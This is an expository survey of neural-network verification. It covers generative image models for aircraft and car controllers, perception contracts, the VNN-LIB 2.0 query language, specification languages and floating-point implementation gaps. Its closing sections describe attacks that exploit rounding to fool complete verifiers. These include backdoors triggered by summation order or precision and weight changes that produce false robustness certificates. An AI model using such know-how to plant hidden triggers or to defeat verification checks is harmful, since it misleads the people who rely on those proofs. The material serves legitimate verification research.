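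A network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, each labelled with its true p and θ. In a GAN, one network generates pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the competition improves both. The trained generator takes as input p, θ and two latent variables, numbers that account for other differences between pictures, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view.

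Joining the generator to the controller produces a network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway has four steps:

1. Divide the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angle over every state in the cell and every allowed value of the latent variables.
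3. From these limits and the equations of motion, list the cells in which the aircraft could be one step later.
4. Mark every cell beyond the runway's edge as a failure. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. These cells include every position on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably with no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

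Getting this far took several simplifications. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, note that the original pictures were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, or 216,000 values. The controller's pictures are grey and measure 8 by 16 pixels. The first generator was also too complicated for the verifier, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to imitate it. The generator often produced flawed pictures when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, so they restricted both variables to the range from −0.8 to 0.8. This removes flawed pictures from the proof but may also remove good ones.

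The joined network has since become a competition benchmark, LinearizeNN. Its designers, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, approximate the network by a linear formula in each region of states. The verifier has to prove that

Ax + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + u

for every x in the region, where x contains the position, the heading and the two latent variables, A and b define the linear formula, and l and u are the error margins. Once this is proved, a tool that analyses the aircraft's motion can work with the formula and its margins instead of the network.

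A generator can also describe image changes for which nobody has a formula. Ladner and colleagues report another competition benchmark in which a generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and a point in a latent space and returns a sheared, or slanted, version of the digit. The specification fixes the original image, lets the latent point vary within a small ball and requires the classifier to identify the digit correctly throughout. A pixel box handles such changes badly because slanting a digit moves whole strokes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats the problem as certified robustness to real-world distribution shifts, and also uses learned models of natural variation to train classifiers. A shear is simple enough to write down by hand, so the benchmark tests the method more than it shows the need for it. Snow or glare, which are harder to write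 down, would be a better reason to learn the change from data.

### How well do generated images match real ones?

A proof over a generator covers only the images that the generator can produce. To measure how closely these match the training images, Katz and colleagues found, for each training image, the closest image that the generator can make for the same state. A distance of 1 between the two images is equivalent to one pixel changing from white to black, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image. For the generator used in the proof, the worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The same measurement showed that another generator left out large sections of the centreline dashes. The measurement cannot detect anything missing from the training images, which all come from the same 200 metres of a simulated runway.

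*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) compares generators on images kept out of training, taken from the taxiing problem and a second problem in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. One measure is root mean square error (RMSE), which shows how far pixel values are off and is 0 for identical images. The other is structural similarity (SSIM), which shows how well the shapes in the scene are preserved and is 1 for identical images.

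| Problem | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | original GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | smaller network used in the 2021 proof | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | new model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | new model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
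| Braking, colour | new model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing generators do fairly well on an easy scene. On the road scene, the GANs get the average brightness about right and lose the structure. Yet the grey GAN, with the lowest SSIM in the table, is the generator in the most complete proof about braking. The proof divides starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues had left 38 per cent of them undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled all of them in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor: 6,536 are safe, and 3,464 contain at least one start that ends in a failure. (Most of these failures are not the network's fault. Even with the hardest braking the model allows, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, and the same arithmetic makes nearly a third of the grid hopeless for any controller.)

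The new generators differ from the GANs both in accuracy and in their latent variables, which are physical quantities such as the lighting. A GAN's latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which conditions a range of them represents. In the new model, the distance to the obstacle determines the geometry of the image, and a proof over a range of latent variables covers a stated range of conditions. The proof is cautious because the model allows the lighting to change at every step, 20 times a second. However, it covers only the quantities included in the model, so it does not apply to an obstacle of a different shape.

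With this generator, Akinwande and colleagues proved 4,677 cells safe on the colour version of the braking problem and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 cells were still unanalysed. They also had to replace the network that reads the picture, because the original uses attention, an operation for which verifiers still compute loose bounds. The replacement is easier to verify but less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.384 metres compared with 0.166 for the original.

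Better RMSE and SSIM scores would make such proofs more informative but could not complete them, because the scores describe typical images in a sample, while the proof needs the generator to be able to make every real image. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee links their generator to a camera, and their "real" images also come from a simulator. A weaker condition would be enough, however. The steering or braking rule receives only a perception network's estimate from the image, so the generator can get pixels wrong as long as real images never lead to an estimate outside the range that generated images produce.

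### Stating how wrong perception may be

If only the estimate matters, the specification can limit the estimate directly, without mentioning pixels. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) call such a limit a perception contract in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. It is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true state and an estimate that the system could safely act on in that state.

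The proof about the car in the crosswind already assumed something of this kind when it limited the sensor error to 0.25. A contract can let the limit depend on the situation. Take a simpler car on the same road, with edges at −3 and 3. At each step it moves back towards the middle by half its estimated position p̂, while a gust g pushes it by up to 1 in either direction:

p′ = p − p̂/2 + g.

The car stays on the road whatever the gust if |p − p̂/2| ≤ 2. Rearranged as a limit on the error p̂ − p, this becomes

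p − 4 ≤ p̂ − p ≤ p + 4.

In the middle of the road, the estimate can safely be wrong by up to 4 in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where p = 3, it can be up to 7 too high but only 1 too low. A single limit for the whole road would have to be 1, which would reject some safe perception networks.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define the general case with two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states that the system should never leave, h(x, e) the estimate made in state x and environment e (such as the weather), and M(x) the set of estimates that the contract accepts in state x.

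- Conformance: for every x in R and every environment e under consideration, h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every x in R and every estimate in M(x), the system's next state is again in R.

If both hold, a system that starts in R stays there, by the same induction as in the compositional proofs. Correctness concerns only the controller and the equations of motion, so existing tools can prove it. Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can prove conformance formally, because there is no formal account of which images belong to which true state. People can only test it on images whose true state they know from another source. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the team showed how to prove numerically that a network's uncertainty stays within bounds, which is stronger than what the 2023 paper claims.

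Testers can measure whether a network meets the contract, because it compares two sets of numbers, the true state and the estimate. It needs no definition of a lane or a pedestrian. For pedestrians, the contract might limit the error in the estimated distance to the nearest one, though somebody would still have to establish where the pedestrians were in every test image.

Finding a contract by hand is hard when the errors vary across the state space, so Astorga and colleagues automated the search. A learning program proposes a logical formula that accepts all the estimates observed on a finite set of images, and a solver checks whether every estimate the formula accepts keeps the system in R. If not, the solver returns a counterexample and the learning program proposes another formula. They applied this method to an electric vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that drives between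 rows of crops.

The experiment by Miao and colleagues shows how much depends on conformance. They simulated a car that follows another car, using standard networks to find the lane and the vehicle ahead. Three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 safely. With the networks it completed only nine, all under clear skies. (The researchers had chosen the other five kinds of weather to be extreme.)

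They then used a contract backwards to work out which true states could have led to a given estimate, and controlled the car as if the most dangerous of these were the real one. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. A theorem guarantees safety if conformance holds. Conformance failed in the other 12 scenarios because the true state was not among those the method had considered.

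The set of possible states comes from another neural network, which Miao and colleagues trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. The set contained the true state in 91.2 per cent of the test data, but the theorem applies to a drive only if the set contains the true state for every one of the drive's many images.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, replace the requirement of perfect conformance with a statistical one. Their system lands an aircraft by camera, starting 2,300 metres from touchdown. They fit a contract to

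n = −ln δ / (2ε²)

sampled images, so that it holds on slightly more of them than the target share, with a margin of ε. The contract should then hold at the target rate on new images from the same distribution, with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes about 34,500 images. Strictly, the inequality behind the formula applies to a contract chosen before the samples were drawn, and their algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. A separate test set would avoid this problem.

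Even a valid rate that is high can allow many violations in each landing. At 10 metres per second, the approach takes nearly four minutes, so a camera taking ten pictures a second would take about 2,300. If the contract holds for 99 per cent of them, 23 would violate it on average. A violation may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies.

The more useful part of this work is its treatment of the weather, because an airline could act on a list of weather conditions but not on a box of pixel values. Li and colleagues begin with a wide range of conditions and fit a contract to it. A bound propagation tool then checks whether the aircraft still converges to its planned path for every estimate the contract accepts. If it might not, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions, fits a new contract and checks again. For a simulated airport, the researchers varied the brightness and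 the sun's position, and for satellite views of Heathrow and O'Hare, the brightness and the amount of snow. In both cases the algorithm found a contract that works and the conditions under which it does.

### Using words as the vocabulary

A contract needs a true state that somebody can measure, such as a distance. Many image classifiers have nothing comparable, since "truck" is not a quantity. What people can say about a truck is that it has wheels and is made of metal. A vision-language model, a network trained on pictures together with text, makes such words usable in a formula because it can score how well a picture x matches a word w. Write s(x, w) for that score. A specification for a classifier might then be

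for every x: if the classifier answers "truck", then s(x, wheels) > s(x, beak).

The condition on the right suits verifiers well. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between a vector for the picture and a vector for the word. If the word vectors have length 1, comparing two scores means checking a linear inequality in the picture's vector.

Jha's 2025 talk *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models* presents the approach, drawing on papers by Mangal and colleagues (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2025). It expresses concepts as comparisons, such as "wheels > beak" or "metallic > mane", and measures how often they hold for pictures of each class. The expected comparisons mostly hold for pictures of trucks. For the classifier ResNet18, each specification also has a score for how badly the network violates it. Among the specifications for trucks, "rectangular > patterned" did best, and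 "wheels > coloured eyes" was less reliable. Several comparisons, including "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long snout", failed on adversarial images, which are made to fool the classifier. The approach helps find where a classifier goes wrong, but most of it consists of measurements on sample pictures, which do not prove that a specification holds for every picture in a set.

The specifications are also weak. A bus has wheels and no beak, so a classifier that calls every bus a truck can satisfy the formula. A stricter formula can rule out correct classifications, because a truck photographed from the front may show no wheels.

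A more basic objection is that the vision-language model is also an unverified network. Either network may be at fault when a verifier finds a counterexample, and a proof establishes that the two networks agree, which is most useful when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. A word can also have different meanings in different models. Jha gives the example of a person in military gear who is about to take a "shot", which means a photograph in one model but could mean a bullet in another.

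For the pedestrian, the precondition could be that "person" scores higher than "lamp post". A verifier might then prove that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever the precondition holds. If the scoring network and the detector both mistook someone standing still in a long grey coat for a lamp post, the precondition would be false, and the detector would satisfy its specification without reporting anyone.

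## What must a specification language for neural networks define?

The specification "wheels > beak" for trucks involves two networks, the classifier and the vision-language model, which must take the same image as input. Until 2026, nobody could write this specification directly in VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries, because the language allowed each query to refer to only one network, regardless of what verifiers could compute.

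A specification language for neural networks must define a syntax, a type system and a semantics. The syntax determines which texts count as queries. The type system excludes queries that make no mathematical sense, such as one that limits the eleventh output of a network with only ten. The semantics gives every remaining query one exact meaning. VNN-LIB 1.0, which most verifiers read, formally defined none of the three.

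### What went wrong with VNN-LIB 1.0

A query in version 1.0 is a list of conditions on numbered variables. Names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs, so `(<= Y0 Y1)` means the first output is no larger than the second. The version had no official grammar, and each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what these parsers accepted. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) call the resulting variants mutually incompatible.

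A query also could not state which kind of number its variables were. No real number satisfies X + 1 = X, but 16,777,216 does in the 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that most networks use, because the next number in that format is 16,777,218 and the sum rounds back down. Two verifiers could therefore give opposite answers to the same query, each correct for the arithmetic it assumed.

Because a query could cover only one network, people merged several networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verifier then examines a different file from the ones the system runs. If the merged file contains two copies of a network, the verifier also cannot reuse the bounds it has computed for one copy on the other. People sometimes had to alter even a single network. In LinearizeNN, the benchmark about the taxiing aircraft, the allowed range of steering angles depends on the aircraft's position.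 The designers had to add a connection that copies the inputs to the outputs so that the query could compare the two.

Without a semantics, nobody can prove that a verifier checks the property that a query expresses, or that a program for simplifying queries preserves their meaning. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that users must also negate every property by hand, because they can only ask for a counterexample. To verify that the third of ten classes always scores highest, the user has to write that some other class scores at least as high. The language also has no way to refer to all pixels at once, so each input needs its own lower and upper limit. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but the query for a network with 792 inputs runs to a couple of thousand lines.

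### Why the network file makes this harder

SMT-LIB solved similar problems for general-purpose solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. An SMT-LIB query contains everything the solver needs, whereas a VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file. Roy and colleagues defend this arrangement because the verifier reads the same file that people deploy, and nobody has to rewrite the network as formulas. But the meaning of the query then depends on the meaning of the file, and ONNX has no formal semantics.

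The documentation barely explains how to compute convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers. When Cordeiro and colleagues consulted it in September 2024, its only description of the computation was that the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". (A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions.) For several other operations, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for the details.

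In 2024, a working group formed to define the semantics of a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems. Roy and colleagues reported in 2026 that the group had not announced a release date. Even a finished definition would solve only part of the problem, because ONNX keeps changing, and a query language tied to one version would need a new edition for every release.

### Leaving blanks for the file format

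VNN-LIB 2.0 avoids this with what Roy and colleagues call a *network theory*. It lists everything the query language needs to know about a file format and leaves the answers blank. Whoever describes a particular version of ONNX has to fill in:

- the available kinds of number, such as float32 or int32, and the values each can take
- what counts as a tensor or a network, and how to determine its shape and number types
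- how to refer to an intermediate result inside a network
- which function of the inputs the network computes for each result
- what arithmetic and comparisons mean for these numbers.

The rest of the standard refers only to these entries, so if a future release of ONNX adds a number type, the entries must be updated but VNN-LIB does not change. The verifier selects the set of entries that matches the version recorded in the network file. If a query involves files with different versions, the verifier should currently report an error.

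This gives every VNN-LIB query an exact semantics, provided that somebody states precisely what the network file computes. ONNX still lacks such a statement, so the definition of convolution remains as vague as before.

### A query that uses one network twice

Suppose a network reads a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a braking force. At the same distance, a higher speed should never lead to weaker braking. This property, monotonicity, compares two runs of one network, so version 1.0 could not express it without a merged file. In version 2.0, after an opening line that gives the version, the query is:

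```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))

(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] C[0]) (<= C[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= A[1] 0.0) (<= A[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (< D[0] B[0]))
```

The first block declares a network f with two inputs, together called A, and one output, B. The second declares f2, and `equal-to` means that f2 is the same file as f, so C and D are the inputs and output of a second run. Counting starts at zero, so A[0] is the speed in the first run and A[1] is the distance. The first assertion puts both speeds between 0 and 1, with the second at least as high as the first. The next two put the distance in the same range and make it equal in both runs. The last assertion requires weaker braking at the higher speed,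 which is the violation. If no A and C satisfy all four assertions, the network is monotonic in speed.

`equal-to` lets a verifier apply limits computed for f to f2 as well. The similar keyword `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A network can also have several inputs and outputs, and a query can restrict an intermediate result by giving its name in the ONNX file. Other names in a query need not match the file, so people can re-export a network without rewriting their queries, unless the export changes the name of an intermediate result they use.

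The truck specification can now be written, with one declaration for each network and conditions that make the two pictures equal. It would be long, because the language has no condition that sets whole tensors equal, and a picture of VGG-16's input size would need 150,528 separate equations. The language supports only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-grid benchmark's sines and cosines still have to be built into the network.

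### Types and meaning

Strict typing rules require both sides of a comparison, and all terms of a sum, to have the same number type. A query may not add a 16-bit floating-point number to a 32-bit one, although the conversion would be safe. The constant 0.5 can be used with a float32 but presumably not with an int32. Every index must fit the declared shape, so A[2] would be an error in the braking query. Constants get their type from the variables around them, so `(<= 0.0 1.0)`, which contains no variables, is not a legal condition, although it is true.

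The inputs and outputs in each network file must also match the network's declaration in number, type and shape. Two networks linked by `equal-to` must be the same file, so two different files that compute the same function do not qualify.

To state what a query means, let M be the assignment of a network file to each declared network, and X an assignment of a tensor to each declared input. The networks compute every output and intermediate result from X, so all variables have values. The query is satisfiable if

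there is an X for which every assertion is true.

In the braking query, X consists of A and C, and the network determines B and D.

Most current verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results. Roy and colleagues did not want to declare these tools non-compliant, so they added a type called `real`. Someone who writes `real` in place of `float32` throughout a query allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the proof may not hold for the program that runs. Formally, `real` belongs to a second network theory, derived from the first by changing the numbers and the function that the file represents. For example, the condition X + 1 = X is satisfiable with `float32`, because of rounding, but not with `real`.

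Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in the theorem prover Agda, which checks that the syntax, types and semantics fit together. Others can use the Agda definition to prove that a verifier or compiler treats queries correctly, but it does not yet establish anything about an existing verifier.

### The new version in competition

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and tools fell back on 1.0 when they did not support something in 2.0. The extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include, tested the new features better because four of its benchmarks, with 50 instances each, existed only in version 2.0.

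| Benchmark | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples by α,β-CROWN | Tools that settled any instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear cruise control | 34 | 16 | 5 |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu networks | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| Monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Multimodal network ("smart turn") | 0 | 50 | 2 |

Most of the competing tools neither proved nor disproved any instance in these benchmarks. The last two rows contain no proofs because every instance has a counterexample. Four tools found all 50 counterexamples for monotonicity, but the benchmark does not measure how well verifiers can prove that a network is monotonic.

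In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN's 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples account for all 50 instances, yet PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17 counterexamples. At least one instance therefore has both a proof and a counterexample, and the organisers penalised neither. The likely reason is a rounding rule, under which a counterexample that meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against another tool's proof. An exact semantics cannot settle such borderline cases as long as the tools calculate with rounded numbers.

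The standard comes with software for reading queries, but David Shriver wrote his own for his new verifier, Agate. At the time of the competition, it did not support strict inequalities, such as the one in the last line of the braking query. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

### Languages for people to write in

VNN-LIB 2.0 still lacks reusable definitions, conditions that range over all pixels, and links to data sets. These omissions are reasonable in a format for verifiers, because people can write specifications in a more convenient language and have a compiler generate the queries. Cordeiro and colleagues compare the two main attempts at such a language, Vehicle and CAISAR. Vehicle also supplies the link to theorem provers used for the car in the crosswind. CAISAR builds on WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs.

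| | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable definitions | yes | yes, including functions that take other functions as arguments |
| Several networks in one specification | yes | yes |
| Links to data sets | yes | yes |
| Size of an input as part of its type | no | yes |
| Numbers in the published image example | 64-bit floating-point | fractions |
| Conversion between physical units and network inputs | no | yes |
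| Use in training | no | yes |
| Verifiers | all leading ones | far fewer |

In both languages, a specification of robustness for a whole set of images takes about a page. The user defines once what it means for an image to be within ε of another, and the compiler repeats the definition for each pixel and each image. Vehicle is *dependently typed*, which means that a type can contain values, such as the number 28 in "an image of 28 by 28 pixels". Its compiler can therefore reject a specification that applies a network to an image of the wrong size. In CAISAR, this mistake can go undetected until the program runs. However, CAISAR can pass one specification to many verifiers and let them work together, which Vehicle cannot do.

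A convenient specification language does not enable verifiers to prove new kinds of property. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) stress that Vehicle can compile only what its verifier, Marabou, supports. One limit is linearity, so a specification cannot multiply two network outputs. Another limit concerns statements that combine "for every" with "there is". A user can write "for every state there is a command that keeps the car on the road", but its negation is "there is a state such that every command fails". A verifier that searches for a single input cannot settle that, so Vehicle produces an error. Because some specifications exceed 300 lines, the compiler also identifies which part caused the error and shows the user why.

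### Turning a formula into a training loss

Networks often fail to learn a property from data alone, so people also use specifications in training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. A formula that is only true or false doesn't show which small changes to the weights would bring the network closer to satisfying it, so a *differentiable logic* translates the formula into a number that shows this.

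In the logic called DL2, the condition a ≤ b becomes

max(a − b, 0).

This is zero when the condition holds and otherwise equals the size of the violation. "And" becomes addition. For the car in the crosswind, the quantity z = c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s must lie between −1.25 and 1.25, so the loss is

max(z − 1.25, 0) + max(−1.25 − z, 0).

If the network produces z = 2 for some pair of readings, the loss is 0.75, and training changes the weights to reduce z. The property applies only to readings of up to 3.25 in size. Vehicle uses this precondition to choose the readings on which to evaluate the network, but does not include it in the loss.

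Vehicle offers DL2 and four alternatives, Gödel, Product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. The four alternatives come from fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They agree with ordinary logic when every part of a formula is fully true or fully false, but give different results for values in between. Suppose a property requires p ≤ 1 and q ≤ 1, and each requirement's degree of truth is 1 minus the size of its violation. Network A produces p = 1.5 and q = 1.5, and network B produces p = 1.8 and q = 1.

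| Logic | How it combines two conditions with "and" | A | B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (loss) | adds the violations | 1.0 | 0.8 | B |
| Gödel (truth) | takes the smaller degree | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Product (truth) | multiplies the degrees | 0.25 | 0.2 | A |
| Łukasiewicz (truth) | adds the degrees and subtracts 1, but never goes below 0 | 0 | 0.2 | B |

The choice of logic therefore affects what the network learns. With Gödel logic, training works only on the worse of the two violations. With Łukasiewicz logic, the result is 0 whenever the degrees of truth add up to less than 1, so a small improvement may leave the result unchanged and give training no gradient to follow.

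"Or" can cause a worse problem, because Łukasiewicz logic adds the two degrees of truth and caps the sum at 1. If the property had required p ≤ 1 *or* q ≤ 1, network A would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which means fully true, although both conditions fail. A translation therefore needs a proof that it agrees with the original formula. Daggitt and colleagues report proving in Agda that Vehicle's loss functions and its verifier queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense".

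Even a faithful translation of a specification into a loss function does not guarantee that the trained network satisfies the specification, because training evaluates the loss on a finite number of inputs and may never bring it to zero. How to train a network with such a guarantee is an open problem, so people still have to run a verifier afterwards.

### One language for everything, or better connections between tools?

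Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a complete framework would need five things: an exact semantics, a way to close the embedding gap, a way to close the implementation gap, proof certificates, and support for training. No existing tool has all five, and they describe two ways to build one that does.

The more ambitious approach is a single dependently typed language for writing the training program, the network and the properties of both. A network's type could include its robustness, and the compiler would accept the network only with a proof of that robustness. The program would contain the proof and the type checker would check it, so no separate certificate would be needed. If a specification assumed real numbers, a program using machine arithmetic would not compile.

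Cordeiro and colleagues call this the ideal but give several reasons not to expect it soon. Machine learning already runs on established software in Python and C, whose users have little reason to switch. Checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult. The guarantees also don't cover calls to unverified outside libraries, which fast training depends on. The user would have to write every conversion across the embedding gap explicitly, but somebody would still have to prove that a property survives the conversion.

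*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial test of this idea so far. It presents a machine-learning framework built inside Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The user defines a network much as in PyTorch, and the framework turns it into a graph of basic operations with an exact meaning. It can evaluate the same graph with real numbers for theorems, 32-bit numbers for execution and intervals for bound propagation, so users don't need an exported copy that might differ from the original. Shapes are part of the types, so a network whose layers do not fit together does not compile. George and colleagues also proved that training computes the correct derivatives for every supported network if the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct.

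These are advances in semantics and training, but the verification results are modest. On 30 robustness queries for small classifiers of handwritten digits, interval propagation in Lean proved none and linear bounds proved 6, in 14 to 23 seconds depending on the variant. An α-CROWN program outside the checker found bounds for 13 in about 8 seconds, but these count as verified only once Lean has checked the bounds. A larger test certified 318 of 360 digit images, but the classifier had only a single linear layer.

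The objection about outside libraries also applies to TorchLean. Fast training and execution use code for graphics processors that Lean cannot verify. George and colleagues state what each piece of this code should compute, and where they have only tested the agreement, they record it as an assumption. For the 30 digit queries, a Python script converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a form that Lean can read, which reintroduces an unverified conversion. The checks on these queries use Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, and Lean cannot prove anything about that arithmetic. So even the 6 proofs depend on assumptions outside the theorem prover.

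The other roadmap, which Cordeiro and colleagues consider more realistic in the short term, keeps the existing tools and connects them through *formal interfaces*. Users would write in one expressive language, and its compiler would pass each task to a specialised tool. The makers of each tool would publish an exact statement of what it accepts and what it guarantees, and ideally the tool would produce a certificate for each answer. Industry has worked this way on critical software for decades, using languages such as SPARK and JML to attach preconditions and postconditions to individual functions. TorchLean already does something similar by having an outside program search for bounds, which it then checks in Lean.

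This route is easier to start because each connection is useful by itself, as the quick adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 suggests. Its weakness is the implementation gap, the only one of the five items that Cordeiro and colleagues do not say it closes. A compiler can connect only what the makers of each tool have defined. The interface between query and verifier now has a definition checked by a theorem prover, but the interface between the network file and the software that runs it still depends on the ONNX documentation.

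## Does a proof about real numbers hold for the program that runs?

Even if the ONNX documentation defined every operation exactly over the real numbers, it would not determine what a deployed network computes, because computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A single neuron may add thousands of products, and an ONNX file does not record the order of the additions.

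Most verifiers do not account for the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV all assume exact real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. Their proofs therefore describe an ideal network, and the mismatch between that network and the running program is called the implementation gap. The `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this mismatch explicit but does not bound it.

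### Why one file can compute several functions

Cordeiro and colleagues list the causes. Parallel hardware splits a sum among many processors and may combine the partial sums in a different order on each run. The software may also choose the algorithm. On a graphics processor, a convolution can run as a plain loop, as one large matrix multiplication, or by the Winograd or Fourier methods, which rearrange the calculation to save time. PyTorch and Keras let users fix this choice, but ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, does not.

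Runtimes also fuse layers. If a layer multiplies the result of a convolution by a constant, the runtime can multiply the weights by that constant beforehand. This gives the same answer in real arithmetic but rounds different numbers. Functions such as the exponential come from a mathematical library, and mainstream compilers use versions whose results are not always correctly rounded.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch and found that their numerical errors usually differed after a single layer. They also changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth. Every ReLU neuron stayed on the same side of zero, so the outputs would have followed a straight line in exact arithmetic, but the computed outputs jumped irregularly.

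Rounding can break even properties that are obvious in mathematics. The function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), increases with x. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A verifier could correctly prove that the exact function is monotonic even though the program is not.

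### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard used these errors to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it. They then found the permitted variant closest to the decision boundary and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors caused the network to misclassify it. MIPVerify had proved that no such image existed. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) instead constructs networks with a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour, and rounding errors prevent a complete verifier from detecting it.

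Verifiers can protect their own calculations from rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, as PyRAT does, so that the limits always contain the exact result. Rounding in the network can still put the deployed program's output outside those limits. For the sum with 100,000,000, the exact result is 1, so a verifier with exact arithmetic can report the interval [1, 1] while the deployed program returns 0.

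An attacker can use that difference to trigger a backdoor. Murray describes work by Szász and colleagues, who planted backdoors triggered by the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic. In a simple version, one hidden neuron computes the sum above. In exact arithmetic it always outputs 1 and the network behaves well, but on a machine that adds from left to right in 32 bits it outputs 0, which activates the bad behaviour. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't find the backdoor, because the network never behaves badly in exact arithmetic.

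Some verification methods are so cautious that their slack might absorb the rounding. Murray tested this on a method that uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. Let m(x) be the winning class's lead over another class for input x, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that lead. No input within distance ε of x can reduce the lead by more than Lε, so the network is robust if

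m(x) > Lε

for every other class. L usually overstates how fast the lead changes near x. The certifier that Murray tested, by Tobler and colleagues, calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness for networks that run in real arithmetic.

The certifier still issued false certificates. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found certified inputs that rounding made non-robust, but only for values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual values, from 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no counterexamples. Rounding errors in these networks are too small to matter at such distances, but the certifier doesn't check this.

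Murray then altered a digit classifier's weights to add one million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and subtract the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the output layer sums huge numbers that nearly cancel, which makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. At least 24 of these approvals were false at the usual ε. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier (Fashion MNIST) and at least 370 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

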